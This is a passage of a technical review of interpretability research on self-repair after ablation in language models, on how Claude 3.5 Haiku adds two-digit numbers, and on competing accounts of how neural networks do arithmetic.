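| 0 | removed | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| −½ | half reversed | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| −1 | reversed | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Testing only the doses +1 and −1 would show the same rise of 1.2 in both units. Intermediate doses distinguish them, because the counterweight changes in proportion to the core's signal while the switch changes abruptly.

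When the core's signal is reversed (a dose of −1), the counterweight still opposes the core. The core now favours the wrong answer, so the counterweight supports the right one. A neuron in Gemma whose output promotes the word "wrong" follows this pattern. Its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, was −2.1 logits in the intact model and +1.1 when the core's signal was reversed.

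Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The count of 68 is weak evidence that the response is a straight line, since a switch would also have a nonzero slope, though it is often the main figure cited for the law.

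The better evidence that the response is linear comes from doses of +½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues measured after fitting lines to the other three doses. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model (out-of-sample R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91), with a typical error of about 9 percent of a unit's range. If the response stayed flat and then jumped, a line would not normally predict it this well.

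The fit is only approximate. A parabola through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the new doses, so the responses curve slightly. Beyond a dose of −1 they level off, and the law no longer holds for most units. The test also scores averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements, which could look smooth even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a sharp switch at a common level of damage than against switching in general.

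The law can also explain why some components seem idle until something breaks. One Mistral neuron has an *own* value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. In the intact model the two nearly cancel, so the neuron contributes almost nothing, but with the core reversed it contributes about 0.19. In an ordinary ablation study it would probably look like a dormant backup, although both parts of its response are already present in the intact model's behaviour.

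Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on components that other researchers had selected, using the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped. They applied graded doses to two name movers, measured ten heads in later layers, and this time checked explicitly for curvature. Seven heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of the seven as backups.

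Two other backup heads hardly responded. The tenth head, a second negative name mover, had a curved response. It received much of the name movers' signal through the copy suppression head, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers included that head in the dose as well. Ten heads in one model is a small test, and the count depends on the measurement, since all ten had reliable slopes under another version of it.

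### One mechanism or several

The dose results do not overturn Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | General text, up to a million tokens | True-or-false questions, and the Mary and John sentences |
| Component disturbed | One attention head at a time | One or two neurons that carry much of the answer, or two name movers |
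| Replacement | The head's output on unrelated text | A chosen point on a scale set by two matched prompts |
| Response measured | All later changes in direct effect on the next token's logit | One later unit's total effect on the margin |
| Level of detail | Individual tokens as well as averages | Averages over 300 to 598 pairs of prompts |

The dose scale could plausibly explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If each random replacement delivers a different dose, the same counterweight will respond by a different amount each time, even though its slope never changes. Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this explanation on general text, where it would be hard to test. A single scale exists because the question has two possible answers. With more than two, each later component can have its own scale, and ordinary text has tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

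The two studies' figures for normalisation do not conflict, because they come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues checked three prominent counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the rise in their contributions. Rescaling also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. The team swapped the core's signal for its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream and sometimes lengthened it. They accept that rescaling causes some self-repair when researchers delete a component, as in the study that found 30 percent. On the evidence of both papers, self-repair after deletion has at least two causes.

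The claim is further limited because Ahmad and colleagues selected only neurons and directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Their sample would have missed a compensating component with no such readable link to the answer, and the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to units chosen this way. They say their account would be refuted by a component that has almost no connection to the removed signal in the intact model and becomes active only after the ablation. Their results do not rule out such components elsewhere.

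There is good evidence that many apparent backups are counterweights, including several of the heads that led researchers to the idea of backups, but not that all self-repair works this way. For example, the attention layer that became more important in the Hydra study could be a counterweight with a large *own* value, but no one has applied graded doses to it.

### Recovery from other disturbances

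Language models can also recover from damage to their input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts given to five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then corrupted some of the numbers. The small models often continued the sequence correctly, although they had seen only clean sequences in training.

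To find where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck restored the model's activity to its value on the clean input, one position at a time. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the right token's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. A few layers later, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the end almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed a similar shift.

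Garg and Beck describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. In their experiments, part of the text is missing, rather than a component of the model as in self-repair. The remaining numbers in a sequence usually determine the missing one, so a model can infer it from the rest of the prompt.

One of their experiments comes closer. They removed four, six or all eight attention heads from a single layer of the small model while it processed corrupted sequences, and accuracy changed little on average. Later layers may have compensated, but the other layers may also have had enough information without those heads, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. No one has yet looked for counterweights in this setting.

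A different kind of evidence comes from models that make predictions from tables of data. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six of these models in *Is One Layer Enough?* and found that neighbouring layers often held very similar representations. When they trained a separate output stage for each layer, even early layers supported good predictions. They also built a model that applies one layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters.

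Balef and colleagues interpret the overlap between layers as a sign of iterative inference, and the looped model fits this well, since repeating a single operation was enough to refine the answer. Overlap differs from self-repair, though, because a model whose layers do similar work may survive the loss of one without any other layer changing its contribution. These tabular models also differ from language models in other ways, such as their greater sensitivity to swapped layers, so the result only indirectly supports iterative inference in language models.

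### What an ablation can show

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, the model can do without that component's usual signal on those prompts, at least when the signal is replaced in that particular way. The component may still have been active. Another component may have been cancelling its contribution, a later one may have compensated for its removal, or the rescaling may have hidden the loss.

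Researchers can separate some of these cases. If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, something later in the model is compensating. Holding the scaling factor at its original value removes the part of the compensation due to normalisation. Checking what the responding component contributed in the intact model can help distinguish the remaining cases. If its contribution was strongly negative and moved toward zero after the ablation, the component was already opposing the output and the ablation reduced that opposition. If its contribution started near zero, as with the Mistral neuron, the change is harder to interpret, and researchers need to test several doses of the ablation.

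Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because researchers mainly need to know whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the others, and repair is usually incomplete. If ablating a head removes 5 logits and later components restore 70 percent of the loss, the remaining effect of 1.5 logits is still easy to see. With the same repair, a head that adds 0.5 logits would show an effect of only 0.15 and could fall below the cutoff for inclusion. The risk of missing a component is greater on narrow tasks, where repair can be complete or exceed the loss.

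Rankings of components are less reliable than yes-or-no decisions about them. McGrath and colleagues warn that the model may best withstand the loss of its more important components. If so, an automated search that orders components by total effect would rank some of the most important ones too low. To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. They also recommend altering single paths between components instead of a component's whole output.

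Better measurements do not settle which component to credit for an answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it should be the attention layer that produces the answer in the intact model or the components that would produce it if that layer were missing. They suggest that actual causality, a formal theory of what caused a particular outcome, might help. In a given run of the intact model, the attention layer clearly raised the logit, and a component that would have replaced it did not need to. But the model does not necessarily need that layer to produce the answer, because either may be enough.

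Erasure also makes the size of a contribution depend on how it is measured. In the example of P and N, P's contribution is *x* measured by what it writes to the residual stream, and 0.3*x* measured by what the model would lose without it. Both figures are correct, so a study that reports only one needs to specify which.

Counterweights make it especially easy to assign credit to the wrong component. After the core's signal is reversed, the Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong" becomes one of the strongest contributors to the right answer. A researcher who looked only at the damaged model might label this neuron a backup truth detector, even though it makes the right answer less likely in the intact model.

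## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit. The model needs both to find the sum, whereas the two paths to "basketball" overlap, since both promote the right answer.

The evidence suggests that the model has memorised something like a table of last digits and estimates the rest of the answer. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. Anthropic mentions two simpler possibilities, that the model might have memorised every sum or that it might use the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude describes the school method when asked how it got 95.

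### Operand plots

Ameisen and colleagues studied small sums partly because most language models can do them. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. Its top answer was correct every time.

Each transcoder feature active at the "=" token has an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid with one square for each sum, shaded to show how active the feature is on that sum. The shape of the shading shows what the feature responds to.

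| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical line | One of the two numbers |
| Diagonal line | The sum |
| Isolated point | A particular pair of numbers |
| Pattern that repeats every ten squares | Last digits |
| Smeared version of any of these | Approximate values |

Labels based on sample passages can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to come next in its sample passages. Its operand plot showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also have responded to 7 + 8. An operand plot covers every case within its range, and few subjects other than arithmetic allow such a complete check.

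### The two routes

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" starts with features at the positions of the two numbers. Some represent the exact number, some its last digit and some its approximate size. Attention heads bring this information to the "=" token, where most of the calculation happens.

On the rough route, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for a sum near 92. The labels don't add up exactly because each is the middle of a range. The ranges are between 2 and 50 numbers wide, according to Ameisen and colleagues, who divide the rough route into a low-precision path and a medium-precision path that together produce the estimate.

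On the ones-digit route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates the feature for 6 plus 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes promote both a feature for sums ending in 95 and the output "95".

The middle step on each route uses what Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table feature, which responds to a combination of two inputs, such as a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9. The model needs this extra step because of how features and neurons work. Each one adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. If its only inputs are the two numbers, its total has the form

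h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where *u* and *v* are the contributions of the two numbers and *c* is a constant. It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't respond to all sums of 5 and nothing else.

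A feature can, however, detect a specific pair of digits. If a last digit of 6 in the first number contributes 1, a last digit of 9 in the second contributes 1, and *c* is −1.5, the total is positive only when both digits are present. A later feature can combine 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs whose sums end in 5 into a general "ends in 5" feature.

### Combining size and last digit

The two numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 must therefore be 95.

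Features on both routes add to the logits, so the model doesn't have to go through the candidates one by one. In the invented example below, the rough route gives 5 points to the number 92 and half a point less for each step away from 92, down to zero. The ones-digit route gives 4 points to every number ending in 5.

| Candidate | Rough route | Ones-digit route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
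| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 105 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The right answer wins although neither route favours it over all the others.

This description implies a limit on the estimate's error, although neither paper reports one. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so if the model in effect picks the one nearest to its estimate, the answer is correct only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. A feature that covers a range of 50 numbers therefore can't determine the answer alone, since its range includes five numbers ending in 5.

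The limit also means that the rough route needs more than the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can total anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The school method uses the carried 1 to choose between them. The model's estimate has to be precise enough to make that choice, so it helps that the model represents 36 as "near 36" and not just as a number in the thirties.

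### Suppressing one route at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by pushing groups of features to negative values in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6 or 9, the whole ones-digit route weakened, but the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the ones-digit route for information such as whether to carry a 1. Suppressing the approximate features of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not affect the ones-digit route.

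With the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have produced a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment is stronger evidence that the two routes are separate than it is for any rule about what the model does when one of them fails.

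Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 spread the prediction over a range of five numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so on this prompt the remaining information about size was precise enough to determine the sum when combined with the last digit.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, to see whether the same structure holds for other sums. Most of the connections made sense given the operand plots. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. This is better evidence of a general method for two-digit sums than the graph for 36 + 59. Other researchers describe the method differently, for instance as a collection of heuristics or, in Goodfire's *A Geometric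 Calculator*, in terms of numbers placed on circles.

### The same feature outside arithmetic

The lookup feature for 6 plus 9 also activates in texts with no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues looked through passages that activated it and often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

One passage was a table of astronomical measurements listing the start and end time of each measurement period. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was most active where a period had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict the end minute, 45. Another passage was a spreadsheet in which a cost rose by about $9,000 a month. One month's cost was $26,880 and the next was $35,820, so the model had to compute roughly 26 + 9, in thousands.

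The feature is also active in academic citations. In one prompt, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* stops after the first digit of the year, and the model continues with "995" to make 1995. *Polymer* began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication (36 + 1959 = 1995). The graph for this prompt contains five kinds of feature from the arithmetic graphs, including the lookup feature. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and features for journals founded in years ending in 0. The second group seems to supply the final 9 of 1959, since the number to add ends in 9 for journals that began in such years.

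The model might simply have memorised that volume 36 appeared in 1995, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the lookup feature. The percentages in Lindsey and colleagues show how the prediction changed:

- In the intact model, "995" had a probability of 98.6 percent.
- When they suppressed the feature for 6 plus 9, the top prediction became "997" at 54.8 percent, followed by "993" at 22.2 percent.
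- When they replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the top prediction became "998" at 66.6 percent, and "995" fell to 18.2 percent.

The last result is what we would expect if the model was calculating the year, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The leading predictions also stayed in the 1990s when the last digit changed, which fits the separation between size and last digit. Suppressing the lookup feature acted mostly through later features for the sum and the output, and had only a weak direct effect on the prediction. The remaining 18.2 percent for "995" could come from a memorised date or from an incomplete intervention.

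### When the sum is only a step

In these examples the model outputs the sum, but in a longer calculation the sum may be only an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it completed with 27.

In this graph, the lookup feature for 4 + 5 directly promotes the output "9", which would be wrong here, but it also activates features that use 9 in the multiplication. One of these, a lookup feature for 3 × 9, promotes "27" along with features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9.

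Other features respond to expressions in which a sum is then multiplied. They help activate both lookup features, and they also activate a feature that seems to represent 9 as an intermediate result. This last feature lowers the logit of "9", so it might stop the model from giving the intermediate result as its answer.

The graph only weakly supports that last idea. The feature's negative effect on "9" is small, and the strongest negative inputs to "9" come from the transcoder's error terms. Something in the model suppresses the "9", but the graph mostly doesn't identify it. Lindsey and colleagues also report no steering test for this case like the one they ran on the citation, so the account is more tentative. They suggest that the model may use lookup features for basic calculations in many settings, while other features determine what happens to the result.

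### What remains unexplained

The graph effectively starts after the model has identified the task as addition. In the citation, the model has to recognise a journal, connect it to a founding date and treat the volume number as something to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work. Even for "36+59", the simplified graph omits features that identify the prompt as a maths problem, which Ameisen and colleagues consider necessary but uninteresting. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't show why the attention heads moved information to the "=" token.

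How the two routes combine is only partly clear. The graph shows both promoting 95, but it covers only one prompt. To explain why the model gets all 10,000 sums right, researchers would have to show that the two routes together support the right answer more than any other for every sum, including those where the estimate falls almost halfway between two numbers with the same last digit. The cross-layer transcoder may also hide some steps, because a single feature can represent a series of similar steps in the original model.

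It is also unclear how far the method extends to longer numbers, since the operand plots stop at 99. The method as described would be harder to use on them, because the last digit only narrows the answer to numbers 10 apart, so the estimate would still have to be within about 5 of the answer. That is an error of about 5 percent for 36 + 59, but only about 0.05 percent for 3,648 + 5,859 = 9,507. Working out the last two digits exactly would relax this to about 0.5 percent, and the model does have features for the last two digits of a sum. The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show whether the model uses them this way in longer sums.

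Longer answers raise another problem because the model writes them from left to right. It produced 1995 as "1" followed by "995". In a long sum, the first token may depend on a carry from digits the model has not yet written, so the model would need some information about those digits in advance.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) explained longer additions in a much simpler setting. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, they trained a transformer to add numbers of several digits and verified its whole algorithm, including rare edge cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned addition alongside everything else in its training text, and its graphs fall far short of that standard of proof.

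## Competing accounts of arithmetic in language models

Before researchers studied addition in language models, they worked out how small neural networks do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. Similarly, the last digit of an ordinary sum is its remainder after division by 10. Some accounts of arithmetic in language models build on this work and describe addition as rotation around circles. Others describe it as a collection of narrow rules, though both descriptions can apply to the same neurons.

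### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and reverse engineered them. The networks place each number on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle of the ten possible last digits, for example, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 sits at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The full turn does not change the position on the circle, just as the carried 1 does not change the last digit.

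Researchers later called this the clock algorithm. If *p* is the number of positions on the circle, the network represents *a* as the point (cos 2πa/p, sin 2πa/p) and computes the point for *a* + *b* in the same form. It uses several circles at once, each with a different step size, or frequency. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by ablating individual frequencies.

They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. The change inside the network was gradual. The rotation circuit grew stronger, and the network later lost the components that had stored memorised answers.

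*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that similar networks can learn a different method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For example, 6 + 9 and 2 + 3 both end in 5. The midpoint between 6 and 9 is directly below the centre and the midpoint between 2 and 3 is directly above it, so both are on the same line through the centre. Each last digit has its own line, so later parts of the network can determine the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

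The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 0 and 5 sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so cannot be used to identify the sum. The network needs a second circle with a different step size to handle such pairs. Unlike a clock network, a pizza network should therefore have a weaker signal for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

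The algorithm a network learned depended on its training settings, and some networks contained both algorithms. So the task and the training data were not enough to predict the algorithm, even for a problem this simple.

### A common scheme for small networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only digit that is odd and divisible by 5 is 5.

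Each neuron in these networks responds to a group of answers that includes the right one, and the right answer gets the most combined support. The table below illustrates this for a sum ending in 5. Each circle's score for a candidate digit is the cosine of the angle between that digit and the sum. A circle's period is the number of steps in a full turn.

| Candidate digit | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
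|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −2.12 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The number 5 scores only 0.19 higher than its neighbours on the circle with period 10, but 2.5 higher than the next-highest-scoring number when all three circles are combined.

McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, using many settings and moduli. Simple waves described almost all first-layer neurons well, whether the network used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or neither. The theory also predicts that the number of distinct frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements matched this prediction.

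This is good evidence for a shared scheme in small networks. But because the scheme covers both clocks and pizzas, it can't predict differences between them, such as the weak signal for opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues also could not explain why adding a layer, or letting the network learn its input vectors, cuts the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful.

### Waves and helices in language models

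A language model has to find the whole sum, so it also needs some measure of size. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition, along with GPT-J and Phi-2. They found Fourier features, quantities that rise and fall with a fixed period as a number increases. Features with short periods track remainders (period 2 separates odd from even), and those with long periods track approximate size. The MLP layers mainly used long periods to approximate the answer, while the attention layers used short ones. Causal tests indicated that the models' predictions depend on these features. The split between size and remainders resembles the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Ameisen and colleagues found most of Haiku's calculation in features used in place of MLP layers.

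Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line for size. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they describe a number's representation as a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The brackets contain nine quantities, one for size and two for each period, and the matrix *C* converts them into a vector in the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this formula to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 percent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent.

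They tested the formula in GPT-J by activation patching, inserting the fitted helix for the original first number instead of the saved activity. At the best layer, the helix raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average, about 86 percent of the 8.34 increase from inserting the saved activity. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09, and the nine directions that capture the most variation in the activity raised it by 6.13.

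The helix did less well on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix raised the right logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions and 7.86 for the real activity. The representation of a number therefore seems to contain something useful for multiplication that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this helix into logits. Their main evidence is that a helix for *a* + *b* can replace the activity at the last position. At some layers, this helix, which has nine parameters, works better than 27 directions chosen to capture variation.

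This is strong evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that they compute it by rotation. Neurons that looked up the answer and wrote it in helical form would pass the same test. The patching also used only sums that the models got right, so the experiments don't explain why GPT-J gets about one in five wrong.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, rather than a coherent algorithm or memorised answers.

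The researchers first used patching to find the circuit for each of the four basic operations in Llama 3 8B. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 96 percent of its full performance, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. A few attention heads carried the numbers to the last position, and MLP layers from the middle of the model onward produced the answer. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough to calculate correctly.

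Nikankin and colleagues then plotted these neurons' activations against the operands. One neuron that contributes to "226 − 68 =" is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the range of one input. Each adds a little to the right answer's logit, and together these contributions determine the output.

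An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most had at least a 60 percent overlap with the prompts the rule covers. Most of the neurons therefore have a recognisable pattern, but the rules may not predict their activity exactly.

If the rules apply to numbers rather than to a particular notation, the same neurons should work in other kinds of text. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama 3 models on arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models' accuracy varied considerably with the notation. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 97 percent of one set of multiplications when they were written as code, 75 percent as symbols and 65 percent as word problems.

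The most important neurons nevertheless overlapped across the three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

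The transfer shows that the formats share neurons that carry the result. It doesn't show that the failed run could have done the calculation, because the copied activity may have contained the answer, since it came from a run that had solved the same problem. The neurons' rules also varied more across formats than the neurons did. On average, only 30.6 percent of shared neurons matched the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 53.9 percent.

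### The same neurons in both accounts

The clearest link between waves and heuristics comes from calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could answer by rotating halfway around.

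Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving part of the model's activity from a month question into an ordinary sum. With activity from the August question, the model output 14 or, for unclear reasons, 114. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of such tests and never output a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the transferred activity contained the right sum in 63 percent of cases. The model does represent the months as a circle, but it does not use that circle for the addition.

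Days of the week and hours of the day worked the same way, and all of these tasks relied on 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and it writes to the Fourier features with the same period. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues removed these two, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. In the table of cosines, removing the period 2 column makes 4 and 6 the closest rivals to 5, which explains this shift.

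A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in the sense of Nikankin and colleagues and also part of a Fourier feature with period 10. In Llama at least, the heuristic and helix accounts largely describe the same mechanism, the first in terms of what single neurons respond to and the second in terms of what they produce together.

The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons implement an algorithm or a set of heuristics. The details in Llama favour heuristics. One of the two parity neurons is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other is active only when two even numbers make an even sum. A rotation would handle two odd numbers in the same way as two even ones. Llama also cannot do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, although a general ability to rotate would need only a different step size for each. This evidence comes from one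 model and mostly from one layer, so GPT-J could still work differently.

Even a small model can reuse one addition mechanism for several tasks. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, some given directly and others through variables such as "b = 3". The attention layers looked up the variables, and the same MLP layer did the addition in both cases. When the researchers fed pairs of numbers straight into this part of the network, it got 99.94 percent of the sums right. Its neurons very closely followed the wave pattern found in earlier modular addition networks.

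### When a wave pattern is evidence

Researchers often identify Fourier features by looking for spikes in a frequency analysis of a model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that spikes alone are weak evidence. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in much simpler word vectors. The same spikes appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in training text.

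Fu and colleagues tested whether the structure is usable by training a linear classifier to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit with a transformer's embeddings. It scored at chance with embeddings from an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and had a larger spike at period 10.

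A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents a number below 100 by the sum of its digits. On average, numbers ending in 5 have a value one higher than numbers ending in 4, so there is a pattern with period 10. But the value varies too much among numbers with the same last digit to reveal that digit. For example, 5, 14 and 23 all have the value 5.

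Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on altered text to find out where usable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, while preserving how common each number was, the spikes remained but the classifier did no better than chance. Transformers seem to learn usable remainders from the words and other numbers near a number. A model trained only on addition can also learn them, most reliably when the numbers span several tokens. Each output token then requires addition modulo 1,000.

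These results affect some of the evidence for a universal representation. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families share the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Number frequencies in text could explain at least part of that agreement. More convincingly, a classifier built from sine waves could usually recover a number from a model's activity on ordinary text with more than 90 percent accuracy. The paper also reports that strengthening the wave structure can reduce arithmetic errors. The causal tests on GPT-J and Llama also provide evidence beyond the spikes, since they changed the models' answers.

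Fourier features may still matter less in some models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which can read sums from text or images. They found 22 directions in the residual stream that control the answer. Swapping the activity along these directions usually swapped the whole number. The 11 directions that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23 percent of this effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

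Part of the gap could come from how the two models write numbers. Llama writes any number up to 999 as a single token, while Gemma writes one digit at a time and so has to keep the rest of the answer available. Juan and colleagues found that 13 of the 22 directions had little effect on the digit Gemma was about to write. When two answers began with the same digit, swapping the activity in those 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the other answer in 77.6 percent of cases. Gemma therefore has information about the second digit before it writes the first.

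A Fourier analysis can also give a weak result when it tests for the wrong waves. Earlier studies of small transformers that had learned multiplication modulo a prime number found that the networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the analysis, because only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are put in a different order.

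The order comes from powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder of 12 after division by 7. This turns multiplication into addition, which the clock method can perform. By the same reasoning, the low figure for Gemma is evidence against the standard Fourier features but not against every simple scheme.

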